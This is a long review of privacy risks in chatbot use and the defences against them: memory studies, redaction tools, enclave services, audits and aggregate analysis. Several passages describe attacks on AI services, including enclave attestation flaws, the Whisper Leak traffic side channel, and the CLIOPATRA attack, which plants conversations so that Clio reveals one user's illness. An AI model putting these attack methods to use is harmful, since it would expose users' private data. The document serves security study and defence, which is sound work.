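*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Only 4% of the entries came from an explicit request to remember or forget something, and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% described the user's state of mind, such as their feelings, goals or beliefs. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store health information unless the user asked it to, but 35% of the participants had health information in their entries. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels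 matched those of human reviewers 74% of the time.

Zaman and Hoque found much the same in the donated histories, where users had requested fewer than 5% of 7,051 entries. They also report that 41% of the entries contained health information, but their risk scores put 82% in the category for no personal health data, so at least one figure must be wrong. Their examples are more worrying, because they show that ChatGPT had turned a question about a current symptom into a lasting description of the user, such as someone with "a persistent dry cough". An entry like that can outlast the illness and affect later answers. OpenAI has since replaced the list of entries with a summary by default, and data exports no longer seem to include the entries, which makes such studies harder to repeat.

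Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a defence that predicts which sensitive facts ChatGPT might store from a message and suggests a different wording. The Leeds user could ask how "a person with type 1 diabetes" should eat around night shifts, without writing "I". In the researchers' tests, more than 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user, and they kept roughly the same meaning. Rewording may keep the diagnosis out of the assistant's memory, but the question still reaches the provider. An observer could assume that people ask about themselves, as Zaman and Garimella instructed their model to do.

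## Whether people can judge and reduce the risk themselves

A user who realises that "ward" gives away their job can leave the word out without any software. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such clues and can remove them. They showed 240 US adults comments from SynthPAI, the set of invented posts labelled with their authors' attributes.

### Guessing what a model could infer

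The researchers chose 32 comments, four for each of eight attributes, and preferred comments that revealed only one attribute. Each participant saw four comments and rated on a five-point scale how likely a language model was to infer each attribute. The researchers then told the participant which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it.

Participants rated the right attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Random answers would do so 40% of the time, since those are two of the five points on the scale. Only 8% of participants spotted all four attributes. Another 14% missed all four, which is about the share that random answers would produce. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them.

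Participants spotted location most often (67% of the time) and occupation, the main thing the Leeds message reveals, least often (21%).

A second score also gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes. Participants averaged 0.58 on it, compared with 0.40 for random answers. But answering "very likely" to everything would have scored 0.50, so the comparison with random answers makes the participants' judgment look better than it was.

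### Rewriting the text

A language model then tried to infer the attribute from each rewrite. Wang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the same task as the participants and ran the comments through Rescriber, a browser extension that finds and hides personal details.

| Rewritten by | Rewrites that hid the attribute |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% |
| Participants | 27.6% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24.0% |
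| Rescriber, using vaguer wording | 12.0% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to hide. If the other comments count as failures, its rates fall to about 19% and 9%. The figures also seem to come from only about 25 comments, so the small gap between the participants and Rescriber's better setting could be due to chance. ChatGPT's lead is clearer, but using it means sending OpenAI the original message.

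To see why some rewrites worked, the researchers sorted 124 of the participants' attempts by strategy. Some attempts used more than one.

| Strategy | Share of attempts using it | Success rate in this sample |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Abstraction | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

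Paraphrasing usually failed because it changed the words but kept the clue. In one comment, a taxi driver wrote that people respected "me driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still suggests a driver. ChatGPT changed it to "interacting with them", which doesn't. Abstraction and ambiguity worked better because they tend to change the fact the model relies on. But the writer still has to find every clue. ChatGPT changed the Munich Residenz to "a famous palace" but left in its ornate halls and executed monarch, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant who also changed the monarch to a man and dropped "ornate" prevented this.

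The success rates in the second table are too high to apply to rewrites in general, because the researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures. Adjusting for the actual overall success rate of 28% gives roughly 18% for paraphrasing and just under 50% for adding ambiguity. The figure for ambiguity is especially rough, since only about 14 attempts used that strategy.

Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute to hide, but real users would first have to notice it, and the first part of the study suggests that many wouldn't. On the other hand, the comments weren't the participants' own, and people may try harder to protect their own secrets. The comparison also puts Rescriber at a disadvantage, because its developers built it to find stated details such as names, not clues to unstated ones.

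Hiding the attribute also didn't guarantee that the text stayed useful. One rewrite that hid the attribute reduced a complaint about crowded "hidden" spots downtown to "People on social media know a lot of places." The researchers measured how similar the rewrites were to the originals, but didn't test whether a chatbot could still give a good answer.

### Letting the user choose what to hide

Like other redaction tools, the *Rescriber* extension (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds and restores details, but it leaves the final decision to the user. A language model highlights the personal details in a message, and the user can keep each one, replace it with a placeholder or accept a vaguer version. In a request for a day's itinerary in New York, "I live at 153 W 57th St" might become "I live near Central Park".

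One version uses Llama 3 8B, which can run on the user's own computer. A comparison version uses GPT-4o, which can't. In a detection test, Llama found 63% of the personal details and GPT-4o found 88%.

Twelve ChatGPT users tried both versions, on a task the researchers invented and on a prompt of their own. In the 84% of attempts where they were satisfied with ChatGPT's answer, they hid an average of 8.0 details with the GPT-4o version and 4.1 with the Llama version. The averages depend heavily on the task. Participants hid 30 details when the prompt contained a table of data, but only 1.3 in their own prompts, perhaps because many had avoided bringing their most personal ones to a recorded session.

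Participants rated the two versions about equally for protection, although the Llama version hid only half as many details. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference in opinion, but the result fits the fact that users can't easily see what a detector has missed. Zhou, Wu and colleagues warn that this could give people a "false sense of privacy". One participant did notice a missed detail and immediately lost trust in the tool. Others thought hiding one or two details, such as their height or weight, would be enough, which underestimates how much an observer can learn by combining the rest.

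All twelve participants already worried about privacy, and eleven had tried to limit what they told ChatGPT. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who have never thought about privacy.

### Whether people use the controls they have

Most people don't use the privacy controls that chatbots already offer. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), surveyed 211 people in the United Kingdom who used a chatbot at least once a month:

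| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had deleted their chat history | 31.3% |
| Had removed sensitive details from a prompt | 27.0% |
| Had read the privacy policy | 23.7% |
| Knew they could opt out of having their chats used for training | 28.9% |
| Had opted out | 7.1% |

Sixty-one respondents knew about the opt-out, but only 15 had used it, so lack of awareness only partly explains why few people opt out. About 36% thought that opting out would remove what the model had already learned from their chats, but it only affects future training. Opting out also doesn't stop the provider from inferring things about users, because the provider still receives every message.

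Respondents were most protective of details that identify a person or give access to money. When asked to assume the information was relevant to their task, 93% were not at all willing to share banking details, compared with 21% for health history and 10% for general facts such as age and gender. Few had thought about inference, and only 20% had heard of the idea that a company might use someone's budgeting questions to predict their finances and sell the predictions to credit agencies, though 80% thought it possible.

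*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States and found that 41% said they were likely or very likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. These are intentions, and people often intend to change settings but never do. The researchers also recruited through social media and their own contacts, and their sample was younger and better educated than the country as a whole. The gap between 41% and 7% doesn't measure how often good intentions fail, because the surveys asked different questions in different countries.

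### Warnings before sending

A warning can reach users just before they disclose something, while they can still change the message. To give that warning, software on the user's device has to recognise the risk quickly. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for training such software, described in *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models* (accepted for the data mining conference KDD 2026).

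Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label about 250,000 real queries in English and Chinese, marking whether each query revealed anything private, which phrases did so, and what they revealed. They then trained small models to do the same. The best results were 87.6% accuracy on whether a query revealed anything, an F1 score of 74.3% on finding the phrases, and 44.7% on explaining what they revealed. A warning based on these models would often highlight the right words but give a wrong or incomplete reason. The researchers say this performance falls short of what a practical tool needs.

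The labels also leave out much of what such a warning might be expected to catch, because GPT-4o had to ignore anything that required speculation about the user. A model trained on these labels would probably flag the diabetes in the Leeds message but might not warn that "band 6" and "ward" suggest a nurse.

University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) calls the work preliminary and describes tools that "could one day warn users" before they send a message. It also quotes Tang's claim that small trained models can detect privacy risks better than much larger cloud systems and give users more control. The paper partly supports the claim about detection, since a model with 1 billion parameters that was trained for the task beat one with 72 billion that wasn't. But GPT-4o, a cloud model, supplied the answers used for scoring, so the test can't show that small models do better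 than GPT-4o. On user control, the researchers didn't test whether warnings change what people send.

In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a privacy warning on ten computer science students. The students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails, first without warnings and then with them. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a name, email address, phone number, postal address, social security number or date of birth. It offered to remove the detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a false one.

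Before the sessions, three of the ten students mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect themselves. At least a week afterwards, all ten did. This measures a change in what they could remember, not in how they used chatbots at home. There was no comparison group, and the panel had shown them the methods they later described. Only two mentioned making details vaguer, one of the strategies that worked best in Wang and colleagues' study.

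The longest of these trials followed people's ordinary chatbot use. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users a browser extension that checks conversations for 14 kinds of problem, including the exposure of private information. The extension recorded problems without showing them in the first week, then displayed them in the second. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks of AI, but the researchers found that this didn't necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour.

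The result is only indirect evidence about privacy warnings. Most of the flags concerned other problems, such as invented facts. The flags also appeared after the chatbot had replied, too late to keep anything from the provider, and the extension sent each conversation to a second AI company for checking. It flagged more than 40% of replies, and people who see warnings that often may learn to ignore them.

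### Showing people their inferred profile

To make the risk concrete, other tools show users what a model can infer from their past conversations. AI Paper Trail, a free service from the privacy company Proton, analyses the 200 most recent prompts in an exported ChatGPT or Claude history. In *AI Paper Trail shows the privacy cost of talking to AI*, Pogorelec (2026) describes trying it on her own history. The tool listed 47 facts about her, estimated her value to advertisers at $185 and gave her an exposure score of 58 out of 100.

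She found the report eye-opening, but one reviewer's reaction doesn't show that such reports make people more careful. The report's numbers also aren't an established measure of risk. Pogorelec cautions that the inferences may be wrong, since people can research a place without living there. Users also have to upload their history to another company, Proton, and trust its claim that it deletes the data after the analysis.

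In Wang and colleagues' study, participants learned what a model could infer from each of four comments; 44% were at least slightly concerned every time, and 28% were never concerned. Participants might have reacted more strongly to inferences about themselves.

### Continued use and extra disclosure

None of these trials shows whether people would keep using a privacy tool for months. Elangovan and colleagues paid participants up to $40 extra for rating the flags in the second week, so their activity is weak evidence of what they would have done unpaid. Habit could be a serious obstacle. One of Rescriber's testers disliked having to stop and check each message because he was used to typing and pressing enter.

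The trials also didn't measure whether feeling protected makes people disclose more. Experiments from before modern chatbots suggest it might. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people who felt more control over the release of their information were more willing to reveal sensitive details.

This would matter more the more details the tool misses. If Rescriber's Llama version finds 63% of details and the user hides all of those, 37% still reach the provider. The user would then have to type about 2.7 times as many details as before to reveal more than without the tool. Users seem unlikely to type that many more names and addresses. But a much smaller increase in clues to unstated facts could cancel the benefit, because Rescriber usually left those clues in place.

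In a direct test, researchers would give a tool to a random half of a group of volunteers for several months. They would then compare how many personal details each half typed and how many reached the provider, and count how many people were still using the tool at the end.

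## Services designed so that the operator cannot read the text

Sealed computing restricts who can read a message without changing it. Redaction and decoys need no trust in the provider, but they change the message and can make the answer worse. With sealed computing, the Leeds user could send every detail and get a full answer, while the company that owns the servers would see only encrypted data. Apple, Google and Meta already run such services for some phone features. Whether these services work depends on how well each company has built them, so the evidence comes from published designs, outside inspections and reported flaws.

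### How sealed hardware handles a message

These services rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. This is an area of a computer that the processor isolates, encrypting its memory so that the rest of the machine can't read it. Even the operator's own administrators are locked out. A message typically goes through these steps:

1. The user's phone asks the server to prove what it is running. The server's processor takes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a key built into the chip. This proof is called remote attestation.
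2. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the message so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The message often travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from the server.
4. The enclave decrypts the message, the model writes an answer, and the enclave encrypts the answer for the phone.
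5. The enclave deletes both.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. An approved program could still copy every message, so outsiders need to be able to inspect the approved programs. The list of these programs also has to be public, or a company could approve a special version for one target. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets the standard that any attempt to weaken the protection must either stop the service or become publicly discoverable.

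### Apple, Google and Meta compared

| Service | Processors | What outsiders can check | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own, and since June 2026 also Intel's and Nvidia's in Google's data centres | The programs themselves, a public log of releases, and a version that researchers can run on a Mac | Apple, which approves all the software, and the chip makers |
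| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD's, and Google's own AI chips | A public record of the server software, and summaries of audits | Google as a whole, including its chip designers |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD's and Nvidia's | Audit reports, and a log of software that the internet company Cloudflare keeps | Meta, the chip makers, and some software that outsiders can't fully rebuild from its source |

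Apple gives outsiders the most ways to examine its system. Researchers can inspect each release, check the log, and run and modify the software, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple has also published the source code of some components.

In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises the same access to the version in Google's data centres, which handles the most demanding requests. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires proofs that rest on at least two independent manufacturers. This partly answers an online commenter's objection, quoted by InfoQ (2025), that a chip's maker holds its keys and could share them, willingly or under legal compulsion. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users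 didn't have all of them.

The security firm NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing Google's service in 2025. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the review, concludes that the service protects users well against rogue employees, but not against a decision by "Google, as a whole organization". In the version reviewed, a central Google system checked the server's attestation instead of the phone, which trusted a key that Google held. If Google set that system to approve a server that copied messages, the phone wouldn't detect it. The review didn't cover the AMD-based platform that the enclaves run on or the phone apps that use the service.

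Google has since promised to let devices verify its server software before they send personal data, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*. It has also published a tamper-proof record of that software and the results of another audit. Phones would no longer have to rely on the central system without checking it, but users would still have to trust the AI chips, which Google designs.

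The same announcement changes the last of the five steps, in which the service has until now erased everything when a task ended. Google plans to let its assistants keep a lasting memory in encrypted storage, with the keys only on the user's devices. An enclave will unlock the memory briefly for each request. This is much safer than a memory that the provider can read, but a successful break-in could expose months of someone's history instead of one message.

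### What inspectors and attackers have found

The most detailed public evidence about flaws concerns Meta's service, which summarises WhatsApp messages. Before its launch, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several. Meta's servers loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have added a program to copy messages without changing the fingerprint. The attestation also included no proof that it was recent, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to impersonate a genuine server.

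Meta fixed both. It resolved 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed, explaining each decision. A separate review by NCC Group found another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The number of findings mainly reflects how closely people looked, so it doesn't show that Meta's service is worse than its rivals. But the serious problems would have defeated the system's purpose while every check on the user's phone still passed.

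Apple's service has had at least one serious flaw too. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher at the company Sentry received $150,000 for reporting it. Apple's openness probably helps outsiders find such flaws, and the reward gives them a reason to report them.

Physical attacks are harder to fix with an update. In 2025, researchers published attacks on both AMD's and Intel's enclaves that work if the attacker has physical access to the machine. Few outsiders have that access, but the operator does, and the enclave is meant to keep the operator out. An attacker might also extract the keys from a genuine chip elsewhere and use them to fake an attestation. Meta therefore restricted which processors its system trusts and publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. Trail of Bits still considers the approach workable if companies get the details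 right.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, may be able to learn about a conversation without breaking its encryption. Chatbots usually send an answer a word or so at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a conversation.

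The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each to a chatbot 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted replies and trained software to pick out the money-laundering ones. They repeated this for 28 models. They scored the software on how many of the target conversations it found and how few false alarms it raised, where 100% is perfect and random guessing gets about 50%. The software scored above 97% on 17 of the models. It scored lower on Google's and Amazon's models, at 71% to 84%.

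OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding a random amount of padding to each piece of the answer. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time or mixing in fake pieces helped about as much with this model, but the fake pieces doubled or tripled the traffic. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk.

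McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless think that padding probably makes the attack impractical for now. Their reasoning makes sense for rare topics, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than real hits. The same point weakens their most alarming result, a projection that an eavesdropper looking for one conversation in 10,000 could find 5% to 20% of the targets on 17 of the models without a single false alarm. Judging by their figures, each test seems to have included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among those would have cut the share of correct alarms from 100% to between 1% and 5%.

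The study covered ordinary chatbots, but a sealed service also sends its answers over a network. Unless it disguises their size and timing, someone could use the same method to learn that a user had asked about diabetes. The relay that hides the user's address may also leak information. Anderson and colleagues found that timing could identify users of Google's relay under particular conditions, though they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes it difficult to identify anyone this way.

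### What a sealed assistant can still infer

Even a perfect enclave doesn't stop the assistant inside it from making inferences. The assistant has to read the whole Leeds message to answer it, so it can still infer the user's likely job and pay, and the residual inference risk from the assistant is 1.

The assistant may also act on what it infers. It might use clinical terms because it has inferred that the user is a nurse, or suggest cheap meals because it has estimated the user's pay. The user may welcome this or find it intrusive, and may never learn the reason. The company could also instruct the assistant to favour certain products for people on that salary. The enclave wouldn't prevent this, because the model could select the products inside it without the company seeing the message. Outsiders could look for such instructions only if the company published the instructions it gives the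 assistant.

Information can also leave through the assistant's actions. Apple's upgraded assistant needs deep access to personal data to run errands across apps (Sullivan, 2026, *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*). If such an assistant ordered glucose tablets for delivery to a hospital ward, the shop would learn roughly what is in the Leeds message. Data minimisation would still be useful if applied to what the assistant sends out instead of what the user types.

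### Encrypted computation and local models

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. The provider could run its model on the Leeds message without holding a readable copy. Multi-party computation instead splits the work among several companies, which could read the message only if they colluded.

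Both are far too slow for a modern chatbot. Anderson and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that these methods could handle simple tasks, such as creating a digital signature, but that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. That figure compares the computation needed for the two tasks and isn't a measured slowdown for a particular language model. Anderson and colleagues expect practical services to keep processing readable text for the foreseeable future.

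Running a model on the user's own computer gives much the same protection today. Nobody else receives the message, so there are no provider logs to leak, no encrypted replies to measure, and no attestation to trust. The drawback is that the model is weaker. In the Papillon experiment, the small local model on its own did only slightly worse than the cloud model with the full message, but the gap would probably be wider for difficult questions. A model of that size fits on many laptops.

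A local model's protection ends if it searches the web or passes a task to an online service. The conversation history also stays on the computer, where a thief or a relative might find it. An installed program may also send data elsewhere for processing. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group EFF, warns that Adobe Acrobat now has AI features that may send the contents of private files to the cloud.

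### Controls inside ordinary chatbots

Most chatbots still run on servers where the provider can read the text. Their privacy controls limit what happens to a message after it arrives.

A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of the user's visible history and the assistant's memory. Switching memory off stops the assistant from carrying facts into later conversations. With either setting, the assistant would not bring up the Leeds user's insulin when asked about holiday packing months later. The provider still receives the message, though, and may store a copy for a while to check for misuse.

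How long a provider keeps ordinary chats can depend on whether the user has opted out of training, which few people in the British survey had done. When Anthropic decided to train its models on users' conversations, it also extended storage to five years for those who didn't opt out, according to Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*.

A court can override a deletion policy, but a service that never stores readable text has much less for a court to preserve. In 2025, during a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order later ended, but for several months users couldn't be sure that conversations they deleted were erased.

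TalkTuner, a prototype that Yida Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, lets users see and change what a chatbot has inferred about them. It uses the model's internal activity to estimate what the model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and social class, and shows these estimates in a panel beside the chat. Changing them changes the chatbot's answers. The women whom Llama misidentified as men could use such a panel to see and correct the mistake. The panel doesn't protect users from the provider, which still has the text and also learns the correction. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, so users of a commercial chatbot can have one only if the provider builds it.

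### Studying conversations in aggregate

Providers also want to know what people use chatbots for, and some publish what they find. Clio, a tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is meant to answer such questions without anyone reading the conversations. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
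3. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
4. A further check by a model looks for personal details in the summaries.

The Leeds message might end up in a group called "Managing diabetes around shift work", with hundreds of others.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams use the tool, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose the questions and received only the groups of conversations and their sizes, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic then gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone from the results. The team could not, but it did link one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software. The test used the three criteria in the draft European guidelines on anonymisation, according to Anthropic's appendix to the study (2026).

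But the Imperial team worked only from the finished results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered an attacker who also plants conversations among those the tool will analyse, so that it reveals what one person wrote. They built their own copy of Clio and added 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, to real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness.

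With Claude models running the tool on 1,000 conversations, the attacker named the right illness 39% of the time, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. Larger collections gave much better protection. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when sure, it extracted 26 of the 100 illnesses from 1,000 conversations, 8 from 10,000 and 2 from 100,000. Every answer it gave was right, but two cases are too few for a reliable rate.

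Anthropic regards this attack as possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. The attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations, and most planted ones would never enter the sample. If a study used one conversation in 400, an attacker would have to plant 20,000 to get about 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance, and that some groups already create conversations in bulk. The danger to a typical user seems very small, but that depends on the attack being inconvenient, since nothing in Clio's design limits what a determined attacker could learn.

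Google's Urania adds such a limit through differential privacy, which caps how much any one record can affect the result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system that groups conversations with a differentially private method and then counts the keywords in each group. It adds random noise to the counts and keeps only the commonest keywords, which form the basis of the summary. If 3,000 conversations in a group mention diabetes, noise of 20 or so makes no difference. If only one mentions band 6 in Leeds, that detail has almost no chance of surviving. An attacker who planted thousands of conversations would change the group, but the target's conversation could still have only a small effect on what comes out. (Kairouz helped to write both this paper and the attack on Clio.)

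Google researchers used Urania to study how people generate and edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators preferred its summaries to ones made without differential privacy, so the guarantee need not make the results less readable. The paper slightly overstates the protection when it claims that private details among the keywords will not reach the summaries, since differential privacy makes this very unlikely but can't rule it out. If the limit applies to each conversation, the guarantee is weaker for someone who has had hundreds of them, because the privacy budgets add up.

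The noise hides rare uses as well as rare people, so a problem affecting only a few users would probably go unnoticed. Like cleaning the logs, both tools protect users from people who read the research but not from the provider.
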